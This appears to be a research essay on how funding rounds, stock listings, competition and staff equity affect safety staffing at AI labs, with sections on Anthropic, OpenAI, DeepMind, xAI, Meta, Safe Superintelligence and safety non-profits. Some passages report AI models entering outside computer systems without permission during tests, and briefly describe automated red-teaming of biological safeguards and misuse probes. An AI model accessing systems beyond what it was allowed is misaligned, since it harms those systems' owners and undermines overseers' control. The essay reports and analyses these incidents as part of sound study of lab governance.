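In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without specified protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that the company might have had to stop development while competitors continued. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and in the same month it raised $30 billion.

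The old commitment gave managers a practical reason to hire safety staff, because a shortage could delay the required protections and the company couldn't move on to its next model without them. Without the commitment, managers can choose whether to wait for the protections. The change could reduce safety hiring over several years, though there is no public evidence that it has yet.

The change coincided with the funding round, but that isn't strong evidence that investors asked for it. Competition explains the change equally well, because a lab that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus. According to thezvi, it committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but wanted other measures to slow AI development to apply to the whole industry. The effects of investors and competition are hard to separate,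 though, since a lab that fell behind would also find it harder to raise money.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, gives a rare view of how the company moves resources between safety projects. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September. The two projects in this phase were a prototype of how the company would work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet, and a way to check that a model's answers came from the right model. Anthropic moved the resources to a long list of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to bring larger safety benefits.

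The company therefore missed its original date without moving anyone to capability work, as far as its own account shows. In October it reported that it had largely completed both projects but had done less on physical security than planned. Outsiders who knew only about the missed date might have assumed that product work had taken priority.

A week before the public prospectus came out, Anthropic changed the roadmap again. It retired its main alignment goal and has not yet replaced it. It admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended, and said it had stopped a routine check of training data because other reviews already caught the same problems. On the same day, it added goals for data-centre security and government policy. These changes could mean alignment had become a lower priority, or that the first version of the goal was too vague to be useful.

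Anthropic also reported finishing a red-teaming goal more than two months early. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with participants in the bug bounties for its biological weapons safeguards. It tested the attacker on eight questions against each of three generations of the safeguards, 24 comparisons in all. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

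Glass.ai included people in bug bounty schemes when it looked for Anthropic's safety workforce in March. If Anthropic replaced those people with the automated attacker, a later count of safety staff using the same method would be lower, even though testing had become faster and more thorough.

### Anthropic before and after its listing

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, and on 1 June it filed confidentially to list its shares. In April it let only about 40 organisations use its new Mythos model, for defensive cybersecurity work, although wider access would have brought in more revenue. This suggests that the funding and the coming share sale had not made it less careful, though the restriction may also have helped to advertise the model.

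Later that year, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work after its models had reached outside systems during tests. Four models had entered such systems without permission during exercises lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to the public prospectus, as reported by The Indian Express. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises as a result.

Anthropic also delayed training an advanced model to protect it against theft, which was costly for a company about to sell shares. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that the draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. But protection against theft also keeps Anthropic's most valuable property away from rivals, so the company might have delayed the training for its shareholders' benefit as well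 as the public's. The delay is therefore weak evidence about safety research that has no commercial value.

In early September, just before it expected to publish its prospectus, Anthropic released updated models that stopped fewer requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users could see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity questions. OpenAI, by contrast, was warning that the safeguards on its new model might block legitimate work. Anthropic may have lowered its standards to please customers, but safety staff might also have made the safeguards more accurate. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they don't show how many dangerous requests got through.

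Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion. Private sales of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day.

Some of Anthropic's former allies had turned against it by then. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports at least 80 signatories. They accused the company of weakening its safety promises, lobbying for rules that suited it and racing to build AI that can improve itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Oliver Hart, one of the economists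 behind the idea of amoral drift, signed the statement.

The statement was about promises and plans, not staffing. Some signatories wanted AI development to slow down and others wanted it to speed up, so their shared criticism of Anthropic doesn't show that they would all prefer a larger safety team. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company was still trying to start a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety, and remained true to its original vision. Neither the critics nor the company gave figures for safety hiring before the listing.

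Anthropic has been a public company for less than three weeks, so it is much too early to judge the effect of the listing itself. Changes in 2026 could at most reflect preparations for it.

### Do cuts to safety work follow the money?

The table below sets the main funding events beside what happened to safety work in the following year or so.

| Funding event | Safety work afterwards | Other changes at the time |
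|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: for-profit arm and Microsoft's first billion | No staff counts; the future founders of Anthropic left | Disputes about leadership and safety |
| OpenAI, January 2023: Microsoft's larger investment | New Superalignment team, which received little compute | Rapid growth of ChatGPT; the board crisis |
| OpenAI, October 2024: $6.6 billion | AGI Readiness team closed | The team's leader left |
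| OpenAI, October 2025: restructuring | New advisory council and head of preparedness, then a merger of safety with research | Models better at cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, March 2026: $122 billion | The same merger, then training pauses and more monitoring | The Hugging Face break-in; plans to list |
| Anthropic, 2021–2022: $704 million in two rounds | A safety policy in 2023 with a promise to pause | First Claude products |
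| Anthropic, February and May 2026: $95 billion | Promise to pause dropped; Mythos restricted; engineers moved to security | Security incidents; plans to list |
| Anthropic, November 2026: stock market listing | Too early to tell | Fall in technology shares |

Several safety teams closed or lost independence within a year of a large funding event, but these events were so frequent that this would often happen by chance. Around 38 of the roughly 46 months between Microsoft's investment in January 2023 and the start of December 2026 fell within a year after one of OpenAI's large funding events. A team that closed on a random day in that period would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of closing within a year after such an event.

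The largest reported loss of safety researchers came in the few months outside the periods compared here. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, and in August Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. This timing fits poorly with the claim that funding rounds trigger cuts, unless OpenAI's leaders were already preparing for the October round.

Anthropic is even harder to study in this way. All but about three months since its first round in May 2021 fall within a year after a new investment, so almost anything that happened to its safety teams, good or bad, followed a funding round. Looking only at the three months after each round would separate the events better, but the results would still be mixed. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team within a month of raising money. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month as a round, then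 restricted Mythos two months later.

Security incidents explain the most sudden increases in safety work. OpenAI paused training and Anthropic moved engineers to security soon after their models broke into other companies' systems, and both said they did so in response to the incidents. No funding event explains the timing nearly as well. The increases may not last, because managers can move people and compute back once the immediate problem seems solved.

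Personal conflict played a large part in Anthropic's founding and in the end of Superalignment. It explains why a particular group left or lost its influence when it did, but not why OpenAI failed to rebuild a similar team in the months that followed, when it was about to raise billions of dollars. Altman and Brockman's preference for work on current models explains that better, and commercial pressure may have strengthened the preference.

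Product launches and competition are harder to separate from funding. Investors gave OpenAI billions partly because ChatGPT was successful, and the money then helped it attract more customers, who used more compute. Investors also funded its rivals. If funding affects safety work through products and competition, the effect would build up over years and wouldn't show in the months after each round. The dates are therefore evidence against the idea that new investors quickly cause cuts, but they can't rule out slower pressure.

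The two labs may provide a better comparison in 2027. Anthropic now has public shareholders and OpenAI doesn't yet, but they have similar technology and customers. If the proportion of staff working on safety fell much further at Anthropic than at OpenAI, the listing would be a plausible cause. However, OpenAI is preparing for its own listing, which complicates the comparison. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Anthropic's successful sale put pressure on OpenAI to move quickly. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already tried to raise money from private investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale. If Anthropic's listing made both labs less careful, the proportion could fall by similar amounts at both, and a comparison would show no effect.

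## Labs funded by a parent company, by donors, or without a product to sell

OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from outside investors and sell AI systems to customers, so their histories can't show what happens at a lab that does only one of these, or neither. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI teams get their budgets from a parent company. Safe Superintelligence started with investors but no product, and several small non-profits are funded by donations. If pressure from investors or customers holds safety work back, labs that face less of it should have a larger share of their staff working on safety.

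### Google DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind, a London research lab, in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. TIME reports that DeepMind then ran for many years with a high degree of independence from Google's California headquarters. Because Google paid for the research, DeepMind had no outside shareholders to satisfy during those years.

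DeepMind's leaders tried to make their independence permanent. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind non-profits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google reportedly told them this made little sense after all the money it had spent on the lab. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. An outside investor would have needed votes or board seats to refuse the proposals.

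Google became less patient once a rival threatened its main business. Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google feared for its search engine after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and declared a "code red". In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain.

The number of safety staff still rose. DeepMind's teams for AGI alignment and severe risks grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, when they had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who is counted. If they had 40 by then, they had almost doubled from about 21 at the start of 2023, while DeepMind lost much of its independence. Their share of the lab may not have risen, because the merger also enlarged the rest of the lab. These figures exclude people who worked on the safety of existing products.

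Compute doesn't seem to have held the teams back. A recruitment notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, describes people as by far the biggest bottleneck. It adds that the team's compute and access to frontier models allow research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab. The shortage of people could come from too few good candidates or too few approved posts, though, and only the second would be Google's decision.

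The kind of work has also changed. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar write that DeepMind's main team for existential risk used to avoid working on the day-to-day priorities of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The team now works closely with the Gemini developers and puts its results into production. For example, it helped build probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

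Shah and Farquhar give a scientific reason for the change. They think today's models resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so methods for aligning current models should transfer to those later ones. The change would also help Google's products, so it's hard to tell how much commercial needs contributed. But the team still does work with no obvious use in a current product, such as research on debates between AI systems, which might let a weaker judge supervise stronger models. It also moved away from one method of interpreting models because the results were mostly negative, a reason unrelated to funding.

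Frontier safety work, which assesses and reduces severe risks, has meanwhile spread from this one team to many teams across Google, so counting only the original team would miss most of it. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists seven safety groups, one of which bans accounts and trains models to refuse harmful requests.

Google tightened its control of DeepMind again in August 2026. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, which engineers blamed on Google's failure to prioritize coding. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab without that title. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains messages from Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and is responsible for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Neither message mentions safety staff.

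Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power to California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Jungco's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* cites a Reuters report that some leaders of Google's cloud business saw the appointment as good for commercialisation. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, one manager is now responsible for both a late product, which is easy to measure, and research, which isn't.

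A few weeks later Google decided to move its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team had about 90 people, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). They tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says some team members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Several asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products.

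Google had argued the other way in April 2024, when *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible AI teams into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Global affairs has also had a safety group before. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a small ethics team there lost its leader in early 2024 while Google restructured it, although Google said the team's work would continue in a stronger form.

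The move could distort a comparison of labs, even though everyone stayed at Google and its total number of safety staff did not change. If Glass.ai had included all 90 people in its March estimate for DeepMind, removing them would lower the four-lab total of safety staff from 373 to 283 and the safety share from 3.4% to 2.6%.

Competition is a better explanation than a shortage of money for why Alphabet took control of DeepMind after first leaving it alone, since Alphabet was rich in both periods. Alphabet was patient while DeepMind's research was a long-term bet, but acted more like a product manager once Google's own business depended on that research. The promise from 2014 did not last either. Google dropped its public pledge against AI for weapons in February 2025, and in April 2026 it let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent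 more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned over that deal.

### xAI and Meta

SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Eight days later Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led xAI's research and safety work, announced that he was leaving. Half of the twelve founders had left by then, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

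The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The former employee also said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", which MEXC used as the title of its 2026 article. Anthropic made a similar point about its own teams when it disputed Glass.ai's count, so the claim isn't absurd. But when safety is one part of everybody's job and hard to measure, the multitask model predicts that staff will focus on the parts their managers can measure.

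After its merger with SpaceX, xAI had four divisions: Grok, Coding, Imagine and Macrohard (Field, 2026, *Two more xAI co-founders are among those leaving after the SpaceX merger*). None is a safety division, though one of them could include a safety team.

The complaints about xAI came within days of its merger with SpaceX, so they must mostly describe the company as it was before, when it relied on private investors. Musk ran xAI under both arrangements. He also controls SpaceX's shareholder votes, including those that elect its board, so SpaceX's listing in June gave public investors little say. xAI is therefore better evidence for the importance of a lab's leader than for any effect of its funding.

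A shortage of money doesn't explain much here either. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, and the company made $7.72 billion in capital investments in AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the unit containing xAI and the social network X brought in only $818 million that quarter. At an assumed $2 million each, 100 safety researchers would have added about 3% to the 2025 loss, so the company can afford a safety team if its chief executive wants one.

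A parent with other valuable businesses has more to lose from a lab's mistakes. By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That sum would have paid the same 100 researchers for more than two and a half years. If lawsuits become a regular cost, even a chief executive who dislikes safety measures will have a financial reason to hire people who prevent some of the lawsuits. This would favour work on harms that quickly lead to lawsuits.

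Capability staff left xAI too. TokenFeed's *SpaceXAI is bleeding talent as fast as it merges companies* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since February and that only a handful of people remained on the team that trains new models from scratch. If that is right, xAI's share of safety staff could have risen in those months even if it hired none.

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of its shareholders' votes. In November 2023 the company broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of its members to work on generative AI products. In May 2025 NPR described internal plans to automate up to 90% of the reviews that check new features for privacy and other risks. That October Meta cut some jobs in its risk organisation and said it would rely more on automated checks.

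Meta cut risk reviewers and about 600 jobs in its AI division in the same week. The AI cuts included some jobs at FAIR, its long-standing research lab, but spared the new group building its most advanced models. Meta was not short of cash, and a few days later it raised its planned capital spending for 2025 to at least $70 billion. So a rich parent company can cut risk reviewers and long-term researchers at the same time to concentrate on one product race.

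Meta's risk reviewers mostly checked apps for privacy problems, so many definitions of AI safety would exclude them. Their jobs are still relevant here because they depended on regulation. Meta expanded privacy reviews after a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that included a $5 billion penalty. As with registered nurses after private equity buyouts, a regulator had given the company a reason to employ the reviewers, and their jobs were no longer secure once software could meet the same requirement.

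### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after Sutskever resigned from OpenAI. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe AI system far more capable than people. Its founding statement said this business model meant safety, security and progress were "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

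Investors gave Safe Superintelligence $1 billion within three months of its founding, when it had about ten employees, and another $2 billion in 2025, when it had about twenty. The second round valued it at $32 billion. Its investors included the chip company Nvidia and Alphabet, which also supplied it with chips. The two rounds came to about $150 million per employee, far more than any lab with customers has had.

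The company's claim is half right. It has no users who complain about refusals and no sales targets that a careful release could make it miss. It also doesn't have to take chips away from researchers to serve customers. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Sutskever said this made its research compute more comparable with that of larger labs than the totals suggest. But its investors paid for a share in very large future profits. They can wait until the money runs out, and then Sutskever will have to show them results or persuade them to wait longer. At $300 million a year, $3 billion would last ten years, but trying to match the training runs of the biggest labs might use it up in one.

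Competition also affected the company without any customers. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, Gross left for Meta and Sutskever became chief executive. In the November interview, Sutskever was less sure about going straight to superintelligence. He had come to think it was important for people to see powerful AI and get used to it gradually, which would mean releasing something earlier.

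It's impossible to give a meaningful safety share for this lab. Its founding statement promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and treated the two as one technical problem. A broad definition would count all twenty employees as safety staff, while Anthropic's rule for mixed compute might count none. The founders' choice not to sell products removed one kind of pressure, but outsiders can't check how the staff used that freedom.

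### Non-profits that live on donations

The Allen Institute for AI shows that donor-funded labs don't always focus on safety. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. It has no shareholders and now employs more than 200 people. Most of its researchers build language models, so they count as capability staff. Some work on safety, and in 2024 they released WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful requests and answers.

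In August 2025 the institute won $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, to build open models for scientists. The US National Science Foundation is providing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic's safety research alone used about $360 million of compute in half a year. The non-profit can afford a couple of hundred good people but not experiments of that size. Nvidia sells the chips such work requires, so even a donor can have a strategic interest.

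EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a volunteer group on a chat server, depended even more on gifts of compute. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for its 20-billion-parameter model in 2022. EleutherAI became a non-profit in 2023 and moved towards interpretability and alignment, partly because other organisations had begun to release large models. Its safety share rose because it no longer needed to do the expensive capability work itself.

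LawZero is closer to the kind of lab a donor worried about AI would design. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched it in June 2025 with about 15 staff and $30 million, and expected the money to last around eighteen months. It aims to build "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check whether another system's planned action is dangerous. Almost everyone there counts as safety staff when classified by the purpose of their work, although a system that was good at scientific prediction would also be a new capability.

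Jaan Tallinn helped fund LawZero and also led Anthropic's first investment round. If both labs had a high share of staff working on safety, the reason could be which labs Tallinn chose to fund rather than the legal terms of the funding.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures whether AI models can carry out long or dangerous tasks on their own. It split from another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023, and in 2024 a group of donors called the Audacious Project committed about $17 million to it. METR doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, since a lab could stop paying an evaluator whose findings it disliked. It does accept free access to models and compute to run them.

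This protects METR from financial pressure better than from the labs' control over access. METR could start testing OpenAI's o3 only about three weeks before release, and GPT-5 about four weeks before. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5, because it drew on confidential information. An evaluator inside the lab could have started months earlier, but would have needed even more permission to publish.

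Donations can also stop suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange set up in February 2022, had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August of that year. The exchange went bankrupt in November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. A company with customers would rarely lose its income so completely in one week. Other donors were still giving, but Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) dominated the field, with about $73 million for AI safety in 2022, so a safety non-profit with no investors may still depend on the opinion of one funder.

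Some of these groups have turned to investors. The FTX fund's largest grants included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit. In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation and raised $9 million from investors. Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts that a non-profit will convert when its product becomes valuable, and by then Elicit had a product that people would pay for. Losing a major donor may also have mattered, and the timing fits both explanations.

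Non-profits also struggle to match the pay at large labs, so a donor's money often trains people whom a lab later hires. Salaries are only part of the cost of experimental research, so a donor may need to budget several times the researchers' wages. In the early 2020s, Redwood Research, which ran experiments on models, spent about 3.3 times its wage bill in total, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did mostly theoretical work, spent about 1.6 times.

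### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The largest promised source of donations is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the risks of more capable AI, but did not say when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged to give away at least $1 billion within about a year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. That money is to go to life sciences, AI resilience, and the effects of AI on jobs and mental health.

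Observer (2026) reports that the foundation gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. About a quarter of that went to two grants: $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in the same year, but the two grants, worth $1.95 million, could hardly have replaced it. At an assumed $2 million per researcher, they would have paid for about one person inside the lab for a year. Donations to the non-profit had also almost stopped by then, with contributions of $4,433 in 2024. This is consistent with Glaeser and Shleifer's prediction that donors withdraw once a non-profit has other income, though OpenAI had also moved most of its activities to the company.

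The new pledges are large enough to make substitution a concern. The foundation hasn't said how much of the $1 billion is for research on the safety of AI models, and its resilience programme also covers young users and preparation for biological threats. If a tenth of the money went to model safety, that $100 million could employ 250 researchers for a year in universities and non-profits at $400,000 each, or 50 inside OpenAI at the assumed cost of $2 million each. Outside grants therefore look like better value if only the number of researchers is considered.

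Those 250 people couldn't do the same job as safety researchers inside OpenAI, because they couldn't change a training run while it was under way and would see new models late or only with permission. They could publish results that embarrassed OpenAI and study other labs' models, and their careers wouldn't depend on OpenAI's managers. If OpenAI cut 50 safety researchers and the foundation paid for 250 elsewhere, there would be more safety staff overall, but OpenAI's next model would probably get fewer checks.

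The foundation's grants don't have to reduce OpenAI's spending on its own safety teams, because the foundation's wealth comes from its shares in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion when it made the larger pledge, and not from the company's research budget. The grants would replace that spending only through people's judgement, for instance if directors who sit on both boards felt that the grants had already met OpenAI's responsibility for safety. The foundation could also compete with the company for staff. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now leads the foundation's resilience programme.

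Grants might just as easily increase safety work inside the lab. A doctoral student paid by a grant today could join OpenAI's safety staff in three years, and an outside paper might show a problem that the company then has to fix. Comparing OpenAI's safety staffing before and after the grants would give some evidence of which effect is larger, but the company hasn't published the numbers. The size of the pledge isn't evidence either way, because a foundation that spent $25 billion mostly on curing diseases would keep its promise without changing the balance between capability and safety staff.

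### Non-profit and for-profit labs compared

The organisations below differ so much in size and purpose that an average for each legal form would be meaningless. Conjecture, a London start-up founded to work on alignment, raised $25 million from venture investors.

| Organisation | Main money | Approximate staff | Safety staff | Compute and model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 4,000 (2026) | 30–50 on AGI safety in 2024; about 90 in the responsibility team until September 2026 | Very large; its own frontier models |
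| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | 20 (2025) | Can't be separated | Large; its own unreleased models |
| Conjecture | Investors | 21 (2023) | 5–15 | Small |
| Allen Institute for AI | Donations and grants | More than 200 | A minority; no count | Moderate; its own open models |
| LawZero | Donations | 15 (2025) | Nearly all | Small |
| METR | Donations | A few dozen | Nearly all | Some frontier models, with the labs' permission |

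Safety non-profits have by far the highest shares of safety staff, but this is almost true by definition. People founded METR and LawZero to do safety work, and would have closed them or left if the organizations had stopped doing it. Comparing them with Google DeepMind therefore can't separate the effect of donations from the effect of being founded for safety work.

Safety staff make up very different shares of labs with the same legal form. At Conjecture, which was funded by investors, the share in 2023 was between 24% and 71%. Outside estimates for the same year gave Anthropic 10 to 40 safety researchers out of 164 people, or 6% to 24%, and DeepMind 5 to 20 out of about 1,700, or roughly 1% at most. The DeepMind estimate was probably too low, since the lab's own figures imply between 20 and 30. Even with a higher figure for DeepMind, the for-profit labs differed by a factor of ten or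 more. Among the non-profits, the share ranges from a minority at the Allen Institute to nearly everyone at METR. The founders' purpose and the size of the organisation seem to predict the share much better than its legal form does.

Growth itself may explain the difference between the two groups, since Anthropic's share of safety staff probably also fell as it grew. Donors have never given a safety non-profit enough money to grow to 5,000 people, so nobody knows whether its share would also fall. OpenAI is the closest case, but it stopped relying on donors when it was still much smaller than that.

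For-profit labs employ more safety staff in absolute terms, but they haven't always spent more on safety. According to a rough model, the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost an estimated $32 million in total in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Open Philanthropy alone had spent more than that on AI safety in 2022. If each of the 373 people in Glass.ai's 2026 count cost $600,000, the model's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, the total would be about $224 million. Part of the increase comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety, but labs clearly employ many more safety researchers than they did three years earlier.

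The gap in compute is wider still, and it limits which questions a non-profit can study. LawZero's researchers can work out how a safer system might be built and test the idea on small models. METR can measure what a lab's finished model can do. Neither can repeat a frontier training run with one change to find out what made the model deceptive. A donor who wants that experiment has to persuade a commercial lab to run it or to open its systems to outsiders. Labs do share some knowledge with outside researchers, though they decide how much. Shah and Farquhar's team, for example, advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years.

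## Pay, equity and what staff say

A lab can fill safety posts only if qualified people accept them. Many of those people could also do capability work or join a non-profit, so pay may change the staff split even if no manager intends it. The effect could go in either direction. If rival labs bid up the pay of capability researchers, a lab with a fixed budget can afford fewer of them, but safety researchers also have more reason to switch to capability work.

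### What researchers earn

Labs don't publish average pay for capability and safety researchers separately, and most of the known figures are for prominent people or single posts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million and additional equity worth $20 million or more to stop staff from joining Safe Superintelligence. In December 2025 it advertised its head of preparedness post, a senior safety job, at $555,000 a year plus equity. The $10 million and $555,000 figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is total pay for a few top researchers and the second is only a salary.

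In a more ordinary case, a senior software engineer who joined Anthropic in mid-2024 received a pay package of $571,000, including about $250,000 in shares, according to Exame's *De US$ 1 milhão a US$ 23 milhões* (2025). A well-funded non-profit could match the remaining sum of roughly $321,000. OpenAI paid Sutskever, a star researcher, over $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit funded by donors rather than investors.

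A non-profit can't offer a share in its growth, though. Exame values the engineer's shares at about $1 million in mid-2024 and $23 million by September 2025. A non-profit couldn't have offered even half of the second figure, which may be too high, since Anthropic's valuation rose only about fifteenfold in that time.

Safety researchers at labs receive equity too, so this gap is mainly between labs and non-profits. Within a lab, the date someone joined may affect the value of their equity more than the work they do. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private shares, said in Reuters' *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* that early Anthropic employees in very junior roles should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. Equity therefore gives safety researchers a strong reason to leave non-profits for labs, but a much weaker one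 to switch to capability work once there.

### How equity turns into money

Anthropic has given staff both stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. These awards vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying at the company. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, nothing vests until an employee has been there for six months.

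The table follows an invented employee who joined in November 2024 with 48,000 options that vest over four years. It uses a price of $1.30 because Anthropic's finance chief received options at that price that year, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

| Step | What happens | Gain before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, November 2024 | The employee gets the right to buy 48,000 shares at $1.30 each | None yet |
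| Vesting, from May 2025 | 6,000 options vest after six months, then 1,000 a month | On paper only |
| Staff share sale, April 2026 | They sell 2,000 shares at $25.91 | About $49,000 in cash |
| Listing, November 2026 | They hold 22,000 vested options when shares cost $83 | About $1.8 million on paper |
| First trading day | They sell a tenth of those at $83 | About $180,000 in cash |

The other 24,000 options haven't vested. At the listing price they are worth almost $2 million, which the employee would lose by resigning.

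Staff of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The April 2026 sale was much larger, at about $4.66 billion, IBTimes UK reports. Since the listing, non-founder staff have been able to sell up to 10% of their holdings, and they can sell up to 35% more after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. Many will have to schedule later sales in advance, to prevent trading on inside information.

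### The $232 billion held by staff

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold equity worth an estimated $232 billion at the listing price, an average of about $44 million each. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), this excludes the seven founders, whose combined stake is worth about $137 billion. Including them would raise the average to roughly $70 million.

The estimate seems to come from adding 1.77 billion options to just over a billion restricted stock units and multiplying by $83. It therefore doesn't subtract the roughly $5 billion that staff must pay to exercise their options, and it includes awards that haven't vested. On 30 September, when the shares were valued lower, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, about $73 billion of it on vested options. Former employees hold some of these options.

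Holdings also vary widely around the average. Hill estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and that as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million. If so, the median employee has little more than $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Sacra, a research firm, more cautiously estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million in vested equity. Both firms rely on models because the prospectus doesn't list individual holdings.

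### Two effects of owning shares

Staff hold awards for about 2.8 billion shares, so together they have even more to gain from growth than the founders do. Like the founders, they have more reason to oppose a long delay to a model than to oppose a larger safety team. Suppose Anthropic hired the 200 extra safety researchers from the earlier example for $400 million a year, and investors valued the company at $20 less for each extra dollar of yearly cost. A company worth $1.5 trillion would lose about 0.5% of its value, and an employee with $10 million in shares would lose about $53,000. If a delayed model cut the share price by 10%, the same employee would lose $1 million.

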